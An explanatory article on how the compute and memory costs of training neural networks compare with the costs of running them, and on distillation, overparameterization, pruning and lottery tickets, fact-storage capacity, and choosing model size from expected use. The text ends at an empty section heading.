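# Training cost versus inference cost: when parameters needed for learning can be discarded at deployment

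## What it costs to train a network and what it costs to run one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values by repeatedly correcting them against examples. Inference runs the finished network on new material. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the network, and the two have different computing requirements. The network that learns best is often larger than the one needed for inference, and engineers have several ways of training a large network and then deploying a smaller one. Whether that is worth doing, and whether a small network trained for longer would have done as well, depends first on what training and inference cost.

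### How training works

The language models behind chatbots process text as tokens, units about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model runs a computation called a forward pass to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the list by a matrix, or grid, of weights and passes the resulting list to the next layer. In the transformer, the usual design, some layers process each token separately, while attention layers mix in information from the tokens before it.

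At the start of training, the weights are random and the model's probabilities are useless. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0 for certainty and about 0.69 for even odds. A backward pass then works back through the layers to compute each weight's gradient, which is how much a slight change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch of text. Inference needs only the forward pass.

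### Counting the operations

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the method researchers still use for counting computation. It counts FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In a forward pass, each weight is multiplied by one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum. A model with N parameters therefore uses two operations per weight, or about 2N FLOPs per token.

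The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows why with a single layer, C = AB, where A holds the inputs and B the weights. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to C, training requires both AᵀG, the gradient used to update the weights, and GBᵀ, the gradient for the inputs, which is used to compute the gradients in the layer before. Each is a matrix multiplication as big as the original, so across the network each takes 2N operations per token. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that the first layer doesn't need the input gradient, since no layer comes before it, but this hardly matters in a deep network. The forward and backward passes together take 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND.

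The formula leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model from Meta, gives this as 6SdL operations per training token, for a sequence of S tokens and a model with L layers of width d. For a model of 8 billion parameters with 32 layers of width 4,096, that adds about 13 per cent at 8,192 tokens. At sixteen times that length, it would take more than twice as much computation as everything else. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks, called experts, N counts only the parameters a token actually uses, although memory has to hold them all.

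Meta's Llama 3 family supplies convenient round numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model of 8 billion parameters and a training text of about 15 trillion tokens. Training then takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and running the model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Divide one by the other and the two bills are equal after 45 trillion tokens served, prompts and answers together. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would need twelve years to get there. One that handles a trillion a day would need six and a half weeks. (The formula also holds up at the top of the family: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports.)

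The 45 trillion is three times the number of training tokens. N cancels because each token takes 6N operations in training and 2N in inference, whatever the model's size. With D fixed, a smaller model would need less compute for both but would perform worse. Raising D can make up for a smaller N. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) write the lifetime compute as 6ND plus 2N for every token served. With enough expected use, reaching a given quality takes less total compute with a smaller model trained on more text than is compute-optimal, meaning more than would give the lowest loss for the same training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models this way.

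### What has to fit in memory

Training and running a network differ more in memory than in arithmetic. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemised the memory needed for a common training set-up that combines Adam with mixed precision. Adam is a refinement of gradient descent that keeps two running averages for every weight. In mixed precision, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers and the updates use 32-bit ones. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same total.

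| Held in memory | Training (bytes per parameter) | Running (bytes per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | none |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | none |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | none |
| Total | 16 | 2 |
| Total for 8 billion parameters | 128 GB | 16 GB |

Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the backward pass uses them (the A in AᵀG). They can take more memory than everything in the table. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues counted 3 GB of weights, 24 GB for the full training state, and about 60 GB more for activations when the model processed 32 sequences of a thousand tokens at once. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them during the backward pass cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

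A running model can discard its activations as it goes, except for the keys and values, which attention needs from every earlier token. Storing them saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the size of this cache per token as two (for keys and values) times the product of the bytes per number, the number of layers, the key/value heads per layer, and the head size. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 8 such heads of size 128, so at 16 bits each token adds 131,072 bytes. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes about 1.1 GB. One that fills the 128,000-token window takes about 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. Each simultaneous user needs a separate cache.

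Shrinking a network by removing a whole layer also removes that layer's share of the cache, but deleting scattered weights leaves the cache the same size.

### Why generating text is slow

Serving a token takes a third as many FLOPs as training on it, but it can take far longer than that ratio suggests. A model generates one token at a time, each dependent on the last. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) attributes both the delay and the growing cache to this constraint. For each token, the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory.

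*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how fast a model with 70 billion parameters can generate text on Nvidia's A100, a chip that can do 312 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes from memory per second. Each token requires reading 140 GB of weights and doing 140 billion operations, or one operation per byte. The chip can do 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it uses 0.6 per cent of its arithmetic capacity and produces about 14 tokens a second. The calculation is idealised, because an A100 has at most 80 GB of memory and the model would need at least two of them. Llama 3 8B does fit on one A100, which takes about 8 milliseconds per token to read the weights and 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

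The standard remedy is batching: fetch the weights once and use them for many people's requests together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, reduces the simplest case, one chip and short texts, to a single line:

time per step = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the chip's operations per second. The first term is the time for reading weights and the second the time for arithmetic. They are equal when b = pC/2B, which is 156 requests on the A100 with 16-bit weights. Below that number, extra requests add little time. How To Scale Your Model puts the threshold at 240 for one of Google's chips and calls it hard to reach outside bulk processing. The main obstacle is the cache, since 156 conversations of 8,192 tokens each on Llama 3 8B would need about 167 GB of it,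 twice what the A100 holds. Batching also doesn't speed up reading the cache, because each request has its own.

When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, it can process all the tokens in parallel, as in training, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, treat reading the prompt and generating text as nearly separate workloads. They expect the bandwidth problem to get worse, because between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold.

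N appears in both of Erdil's terms, so halving the parameters halves the time per step whichever limit applies, provided that the chip skips the missing weights and the cache is small. The figure of 45 trillion tokens understates the machine time inference takes, because it assumes that chips run as close to their peak in inference as in training. Meta kept its chips at roughly 40 per cent of peak while training the largest Llama 3. If training the 8-billion-parameter model had also run at 40 per cent, and a service ran it at 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, inference would overtake training in machine time after about 11 trillion tokens.

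### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also has a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending in dollars and spending figures for three other companies.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference as a share of the two |
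|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The rows for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock-market listing documents. The other figures are less certain. OpenAI's come from press reports of investor documents that still contained projections, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Anthropic's inference figure was deduced from a reported profit margin. Spending has also grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

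R&D involves much more than training the models that are released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs for those models took 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These figures are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

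For OpenAI in 2024, that means roughly half a billion dollars on final training runs, compared with $1.8 billion on inference. A method that makes the final run more expensive so that the deployed model can be smaller would increase the smaller expense and reduce the larger one. The total cost also includes the experiments needed to develop the method, which may be expensive.

### Parameters that serve only learning

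In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean presented the best-known version of the idea that training and deployment should use separate networks. They compared the two stages to the life of many insects, which have a larval form suited to taking in food and a very different adult form suited to travel and reproduction. Machine learning used much the same model at both stages, even though training can be slow and use enormous amounts of compute, while a deployed model has to answer quickly and with little compute. They recommended training a cumbersome model if that helps with learning, then transferring what it has learned to a small one. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea.

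They also suspected that a habit of thought had held the idea back. People tend to identify what a network knows with the values of its parameters, and then it is hard to see how the parameters could go and the knowledge stay. Hinton and colleagues proposed to locate the knowledge in the mapping from inputs to outputs. Any network that computes the same mapping will do. On that view, a parameter can turn out to have served only learning in three ways:

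1. It merges away exactly. If a network multiplies by one matrix and then directly by another, their product does the same work in one step. Two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 hold 2 million weights and their product holds 1 million, yet the outputs are identical apart from rounding.
2. It comes out after training, and brief recovery training makes good the damage. Pruning means removing parameters from a trained network. Here no algebra guarantees the result, so engineers have to measure what the removal cost.
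3. A smaller network, trained with the large one's help, replaces it. Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. None of the teacher's parameters need survive.

The 2015 paper's evidence comes from distillation experiments, including one on images of handwritten digits. A network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set. A network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's outputs. Some of the gap between 67 and 146 may come from the training method rather than the network's size, which would weaken the case for a large learner. The large network trained with safeguards against memorising its examples and on randomly shifted images, while the small network that made 146 errors trained with neither.

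The paper's speech-recognition experiment makes a fairer comparison because it keeps the size of the deployed network fixed at about 85 million parameters. One network trained in the ordinary way classified 58.9 per cent of the sound frames correctly. Averaging the predictions of ten such networks raised this to 61.1 per cent, and a single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8 per cent. The distilled network had the same architecture and used the same recordings as the first, but producing it also required training the ten other networks. The experiment does not show how well one network of this size would have done if all that compute had gone into training it alone.

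## Why a network may need more parameters to learn than to run

A small network may have a setting of its weights that computes exactly the right function, but gradient descent may fail to reach that setting from a random start. The function a network learns depends on the path training takes as well as on which settings exist, and extra parameters change that path even when they don't let the network compute any new functions.

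### Two matrices in place of one

The clearest demonstration is in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018), which replaces a layer's weight matrix W with a product of two matrices, W₂W₁. Multiplying the two gives a single matrix, so the pair can represent exactly what W could, provided that the layer between them is wide enough. Any difference in training must therefore come from the path the optimizer takes.

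Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and let η be the learning rate, the number that sets the length of each step. Ordinary gradient descent moves W to W − ηG. In the two-matrix version, the gradient for W₁ is W₂ᵀG and the gradient for W₂ is GW₁ᵀ. After one step of both, the product is

(W₂ − ηGW₁ᵀ)(W₁ − ηW₂ᵀG) = W − η(W₂W₂ᵀG + GW₁ᵀW₁) + η²GWᵀG

With a small learning rate, the last term hardly matters. The update is then an ordinary step with G replaced by W₂W₂ᵀG + GW₁ᵀW₁, which is the same gradient rescaled by the current weights. Steps get longer in directions where the weights are already large. Since the weights usually start near zero, these are the directions in which they have already moved. Arora and colleagues compare the effect to momentum, which carries part of earlier steps over into the next one.

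Cohen and Razin (2024) give a simpler form of the result for any number of layers in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*. If the matrices start out balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, they stay balanced throughout training (strictly, only in the limit of very small steps). The stretching then depends only on the product W and the number of layers, not on the width of the layers in between, so the extra parameters can be very few. For a model with a single output, one extra parameter is enough.

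### The same thing with single numbers

Suppose the model is one number w, the right answer is 4, and the loss is ½(w − 4)². The gradient is w − 4. If we instead write w = ab and train a and b, then by the formula above, each step on w is the ordinary step multiplied by a² + b². Starting from a = b = 1, the multiplier is 2. The two numbers stay equal and rise towards 2, where the multiplier is 8. After training, a and b can be replaced by their product, 4, so the deployed model needs only one parameter.

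With a learning rate of 0.01, the product gets within 1 per cent of the target in about 70 steps, while the single number takes about 430. Most of this sixfold difference comes from a poorly chosen learning rate. At 0.08 the single number gets within 1 per cent in 52 steps, and at 1 it reaches the target exactly in one step. The product can't use a learning rate that high, because its multiplier is 8 near the target and any learning rate above 0.25 makes it overshoot by more each time.

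The product can also learn much more slowly than the single number. If a and b both start at 0.01, the first step moves w by 0.000008, compared with 0.04 for the single number. If both start at exactly zero, w never moves. Adding factors makes the problem worse. With eight factors, each starting at 0.1, the multiplier is about 10⁻¹³. In experiments with real matrices, Arora and colleagues found that a four-layer version started near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer version still seemed stuck after 100,000. Starting each matrix close to the identity, the matrix that leaves its input unchanged, fixed both problems.

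Training fails more badly if the target is −4 and a and b again start at 1. Both numbers shrink towards zero and stop there, because they stay equal and their product therefore can't become negative. The single number would have gone straight through zero to −4. Cohen and Razin prove that training reaches the best solution under conditions that rule out this failure. One condition is that the starting point has a lower loss than any singular or nearly singular matrix, which for single numbers means any value close to zero. The start meets this condition when the target is 4 (a loss of 4.5, against 8 at zero) but not when it is −4 (12.5 against 8).

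### When the extra layer speeds up learning

So far, a better learning rate would have worked as well as the extra layer, or better. The extra layer is useful when no single learning rate suits the whole of training. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that raises errors to the fourth power. If two weights start near zero with targets of 10 and 1, the first weight's large error produces a very large gradient, and that weight diverges unless the learning rate is below 2/10², or 0.02. At that rate, the second weight's error shrinks by 2 per cent in the first step, but by only 0.02 per cent a step once it is down to 0.1.

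With an extra layer, the step on the second weight is multiplied by roughly the length of the whole weight vector. This length is close to zero at the start, when large steps would be dangerous, and close to 10 once the first weight has converged. Cohen and Razin state the general result that, for losses of this kind, there are problems on which the extra layer beats the best fixed learning rate by any chosen factor. A method that adjusts its own step sizes may capture much of the same gain.

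Arora and colleagues tested this on a regression problem with 2,565 readings from gas sensors, each with 128 features, and tuned the learning rate separately for every model. Extra layers slowed training slightly with the ordinary squared loss. With the fourth-power loss, extra layers sped up training considerably, although the hidden layers were only one unit wide. Adam trained the single-layer model considerably faster than plain gradient descent trained the deeper ones. Adding layers under Adam helped further, but those runs used the software's default learning rates, so the comparison is weaker.

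They also tried a small image-recognition network with the usual non-linear steps, replacing each matrix in its dense layers with a product of two. This added about 15 per cent to the parameter count, and the training loss fell considerably faster per step. The result doesn't show whether the final network was any better, and they expected the effect in non-linear networks to be mixed. But it does show that a parameter can alter learning and then be removed by exact algebra. Engineers have since applied the idea to language models.

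### Spare units and dead ends

When a network has non-linear units, gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the parameters where every small change makes the loss worse even though a better setting exists elsewhere.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often training fails to find a perfect solution that exists, using about the simplest network where this can happen. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if positive, or zero otherwise (the ReLU function), and the network adds up the units' outputs. One such network, with k units, supplied the right answers, and a second, with n units and random starting weights, was trained to reproduce them. When n equals k, a perfect solution exists. Safran and Shamir computed the loss exactly over all possible inputs, so a shortage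 of data could not cause a failure, and did 1,000 runs for each combination of k and n.

| Units in the target network | Runs stuck with the same number | Runs stuck with one extra | Runs stuck with two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

Safran and Shamir also proved, with computer-checked arithmetic, that the dead ends are real and not just stretches where training is very slow. They tested nothing above 20 units, but the figures in the middle column rise steeply enough to suggest that two spare units would stop being enough at some larger size.

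The extra units are no longer needed once training succeeds. In this set-up, if a network matches the target perfectly, every unit with nonzero weights points in the same direction as one of the target's units. If it has more of these units than the target has, some share a direction. Two units that share a direction can be merged exactly into one whose weights are the sum of theirs. So a network of 12 units that has learned a 10-unit target perfectly can shrink to 10 and still match it, even though more than a third of the runs that began with 10 units failed to learn the target perfectly.

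### Width as a search

Extra units can also make up for a shortage of data. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* using a puzzle called sparse parity, in which k out of n switches control a light and flipping any one of those k toggles it. The learner sees random settings of all the switches and the state of the light for each setting, and must work out which switches matter.

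If 4 of 50 switches matter, there are 230,300 possible sets. Each example gives at most one bit of information, so about 18 examples could in principle be enough to identify the right set. Finding that set is still hard because a learner that has three of the four switches does no better than one that has none. Researchers believe that methods that have to tolerate some noise can't do much better than trying every set.

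Edelman and colleagues turn this into a bound on gradient descent. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, τ the error in the gradients and δ a probability. If rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of possible sets, then for some choice of switches, training yields no information about the answer with probability at least 1 − δ. About 1/τ² examples are enough to reduce the error to τ, so the bound effectively applies to the product of parameters, steps and examples. A learner with less of one can compensate with more of another, or accept a lower chance of success.

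Their upper bounds show how width does this. In them, each hidden unit starts out connected to s randomly chosen switches. If s is 10 in the puzzle above, about one unit in 1,100 includes all four of the right ones. Such a unit needs far fewer examples to pick them out, because it has to distinguish them from 6 others instead of 46. Apart from constant factors, the number needed grows as s³ instead of n³, or 1,000 instead of 125,000. A smaller s reduces this number further but makes such units rarer, so the network has to be wider to include one. At one extreme, a network whose width does not depend on n succeeds with on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ examples. At the other, on the order of n² log n examples suffice, but the width has to grow as nᵏ.

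The researchers then trained about 200,000 networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets from 100 examples to a million. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps. This was also true with the standard method of setting the starting weights, which the theorems don't cover. On 16 real datasets of numerical tables, width almost always helped. But parity is an extreme case, chosen because partial knowledge of it is useless, while much of what networks learn in practice rewards partial progress.

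A few units can compute the final function, because whether the light is on depends only on how many of the four switches are up. A narrow network could also have learned this function, given many more examples. The larger network was therefore necessary here only when data or time was limited, and the bound gives no reason to think that width reduced the total computation.

If width helps by making favorable starting weights likely, then choosing good starting weights should reduce the need for width. Kwon, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, found this in networks made only of matrices. The networks had to reconstruct a large table of numbers from partial measurements. The table had low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all of it. Training changed the wide network's weights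 almost entirely within a small subspace, so they built a narrow network and set the initial values of its outer matrices using the main patterns in a rough estimate made from the measurements.

With three layers and a 1,000 by 1,000 table, the wide network has 3 million parameters and a narrow one of width 20 has 40,400. In the experiments, the narrow networks had lower errors than the wide ones throughout training, and training was more than twice as efficient. But the method needs an upper limit on the number of patterns and a task where a quick calculation on the data gives a rough starting point, and nobody has such a calculation for most networks.

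### Lottery tickets

One way to get a good start for a small network is to train a large one first and see which weights mattered. Frankle and Carbin (2019) did this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network in the ordinary way.
3. Remove the 20 per cent of weights in each layer that are closest to zero (10 per cent in the output layer).
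4. Set the surviving weights back to their values in the copy.
5. Train the thinned network, and go back to step 3 until it is as small as required.

The first test was a network of 266,200 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of the weights left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner than the full network. It matched the full network's accuracy with as little as 3.6 per cent left, which is fewer than 10,000 weights. Another comparison kept the same connections but gave them new random starting values. With 21 per cent of the weights left, this network took two and a half times as long to reach its lowest loss as the one with the original values, and was half a percentage point less accurate. The smaller network's success therefore depended partly on its original starting values. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets,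 on the view that a large network contains many combinations of connections and starting values, and that training succeeds because some of them are good.

Three networks for classifying small colour photographs, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, gave similar results. After being pruned and reset, they gained 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy at their best sizes and stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2 per cent of the weights remained.

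These small networks could learn on their own, but finding them took a lot of computation. Pruning a network to 21 per cent of its original weights takes seven rounds, each following a training run, so the small network's own training is the eighth run. Ordinary chips save little or no computation when the missing weights are scattered, so each run takes nearly as much computation as the first.

The procedure often failed on deeper networks at the usual learning rates. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by resetting the surviving weights to their values from between 0.1 and 7 per cent of the way through training, instead of their initial values. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers, could then lose 80 per cent of its weights and still match its original accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million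 photographs. In these networks, the full set of weights seems to do something early in training that the subnetwork cannot do by itself.

Training would take far less compute if the right weights could be picked beforehand. Several methods select weights this early, usually by estimating from a few batches of data how much each weight affects the loss or the gradients. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared the leading methods and found that all of them beat removing weights at random but fell short of pruning after training. When the researchers shuffled which weights were removed within each layer, keeping the number removed the same, accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had therefore produced sensible proportions for each layer but no useful information about individual weights, which became available only after training.

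### What the theorems guarantee

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a good subnetwork may need no training at all. The target can be any ReLU network with l layers whose weights are not too large, provided its inputs are of bounded size. If a random network has twice as many layers and is wide enough, then with high probability one can delete some of its weights so that the remaining network matches the target to within any chosen error ε on every input. The remaining network has at most a constant times as many weights as the target.

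The proof imitates each weight of the target network by finding a random weight close to it and deleting the rest. A match within ε turns up about once in every 1/ε tries, so the random network has to be very large. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduces this requirement by using several random weights that add up to the target weight, instead of a single one close to it. Ten random weights have 1,024 subset sums, so the number of weights needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The random network still needs twice as many layers as the target, but it only has to be wider by a factor that grows logarithmically with the target's size and the desired accuracy. Pensia and colleagues show that one can't do much better for two-layer networks.

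Neither theorem gives an efficient way to find the subnetwork. Choosing the best subset of numbers to reach a given sum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Malach and colleagues show more directly that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every kind of data, because it could also train small networks, which is intractable in the worst case. The proofs match weights to a known target, but in practice training is supposed to find that target. Malach and colleagues also show that the result depends on deleting individual weights. Deleting whole units from a random two-layer network would suit ordinary chips much better, but it is no more powerful than leaving the first layer random and training only the second.

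El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) point out in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* that the subnetwork in those theorems is about as big as the target, so the theorems give no reason to think that the target itself could shrink. They prove that a wide, trained network of fully connected layers with weights of limited size has a pruned version with similar performance. Their theorem allows a fixed fraction of the weights to be removed, with no further training and no assumptions about the data.

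Their method considers replacing one weight at a time with a random value, possibly zero, whose average is the original weight. On average the first-order effects on the loss cancel, leaving only the smaller second-order ones, and the method picks the weight for which these are smallest. In their simulations, removing a given fraction of the weights did less damage in wider networks. This is closer to what engineers do, and it supports training a wide network and pruning it afterwards, but it does not reduce the resources needed to train the wide network.

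*A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking the network before training. The units in a layer can change places without affecting the output, so the layer can be treated as a set of points, one for each unit, whose coordinates are that unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The method finds a cluster of nearby points and replaces it with fewer points, each given a weighting that is chosen to preserve the cluster's average coordinates, the averages of their squares and products, and so on up to some order. A smooth function of the whole set then hardly changes.

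The trained network's output is a function of the starting cloud, so the argument also covers training. For a layer of d units, each described by m numbers, the theorem implies that a starting network with on the order of (log d)ᵐ weighted units will follow nearly the same course through training as the full network and end up in nearly the same place. This holds if the weights are bounded, the training rule treats all units alike, and the result of training depends smoothly on the start. In one experiment, the researchers cut a layer from 10,000 units to 1,000 before training it on a function of two variables, and its loss stayed nearly indistinguishable from the full network's throughout training.

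The number of weighted units needed grows quickly with m, the count of numbers that describe each unit. For a function of two variables, m is only three or four, and with four, 126 weighted units are enough to preserve a cluster's averages up to the fifth order. A unit in a language model may have 4,096 incoming weights and as many outgoing ones. Preserving its layer's averages up to only the second order could take about 34 million units, far more than any such layer contains. Wang and colleagues say that their algorithm is too slow and needs too much memory in high dimensions, and they leave the rate of compression for deep networks as an open question. They hope that real data and weights occupy far fewer dimensions than their nominal number, which would reduce the number of units needed. Until somebody shows that, the theorem gives no practical way to avoid training the large model.

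### Parameters that store facts

All these results concern functions that a small network could represent. A language model also has to store facts, such as people's birthdays and the capitals of countries, and choosing better initial weights can't increase the number of facts a network has the capacity to store.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information language models can store. They generated biographies of imaginary people with random details, such as birth dates, home towns and employers, so that they knew exactly how many bits of information the text contained. They trained models of many sizes on these biographies and tested how much each could recall. Across a wide range of sizes and shapes, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter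 when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not change how much the models stored.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model like Llama 3 8B could hold 16 billion bits of facts, or 2 gigabytes. Pruning it to 4 billion parameters would lower the limit to 8 billion bits. If the original model held 12 billion bits, the pruned model would lose at least a third of them, regardless of the pruning method or how long it was trained afterwards. If the original held only 5 billion, the pruned model could in principle keep them all.

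Morris and colleagues (2025) later arrived at a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any success must come from memory. The two estimates measure different things, since recalling a fact in answer to a question is harder for a model than assigning a higher probability to a string it has seen. The limit was measured on particular designs and could change again, but both studies found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

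A model can store more information without a proportional increase in computation. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models. One with 32 experts used under 9 per cent of its parameters for any one token, yet stored only about 1.3 times less information than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

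## Choosing the size to deploy from the expected use

Anyone who plans to train a large network and then shrink it needs a target size. A language model must be at least large enough to store the facts it needs. Above that minimum, the cheapest size to train and run depends on how much people will use the model. Developers can compare sizes before training by using formulas that predict the loss from a model's size and the length of its training.

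### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed training budget between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore removes 21 per cent of the size penalty, and doubling the tokens removes 18 per cent of the data penalty.

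Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training their laboratory's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60 per cent.

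Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run, but the calculation did not include this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising the training loss on a fixed training budget.

### Adding the cost of use

Sardana and colleagues turned the problem round. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise lifetime compute, 6ND + 2NS, where S is the number of tokens the model will serve. They had to solve this numerically, but their equations reduce to a simple condition that the best design satisfies:

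αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + S/3D)

When S is zero, this is the balance for training alone. As S grows, so does the bracket, and the best design has fewer parameters and more training tokens, which raises the size penalty and lowers the data penalty. The shift is slight when S is well below D.

Suppose a developer wants a predicted loss of about 2.13. With the published constants, all three of these models reach it:

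| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Cheapest of the three after serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 362 billion | 72 | 1.1 × 10²² | nothing yet |
| 2.5 billion | 913 billion | 365 | 1.4 × 10²² | 570 billion tokens |
| 1 billion | 12 trillion | 12,000 | 7.3 × 10²² | 20 trillion tokens |

The 5-billion-parameter model takes close to the least compute to train. The 2.5-billion-parameter model takes 2.8 × 10²¹ more FLOP to train but 5 × 10⁹ fewer to serve each token, so it uses less compute overall after about 570 billion tokens. At about 1.9 trillion tokens, it uses the least compute of any size for training and serving combined, 23 per cent less than the 5-billion-parameter model.

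Shrinking the model further quickly increases the amount of training text needed. At 1 billion parameters, the size penalty takes up four-fifths of the allowed loss above E, and reducing the data penalty to fit in the remaining fifth takes an enormous amount of text. Below about 520 million parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds the allowed loss above E, so no amount of text would be enough.

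Sardana and colleagues give examples with savings of a similar size. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save 17 per cent of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 per cent.

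### How far to trust the prediction

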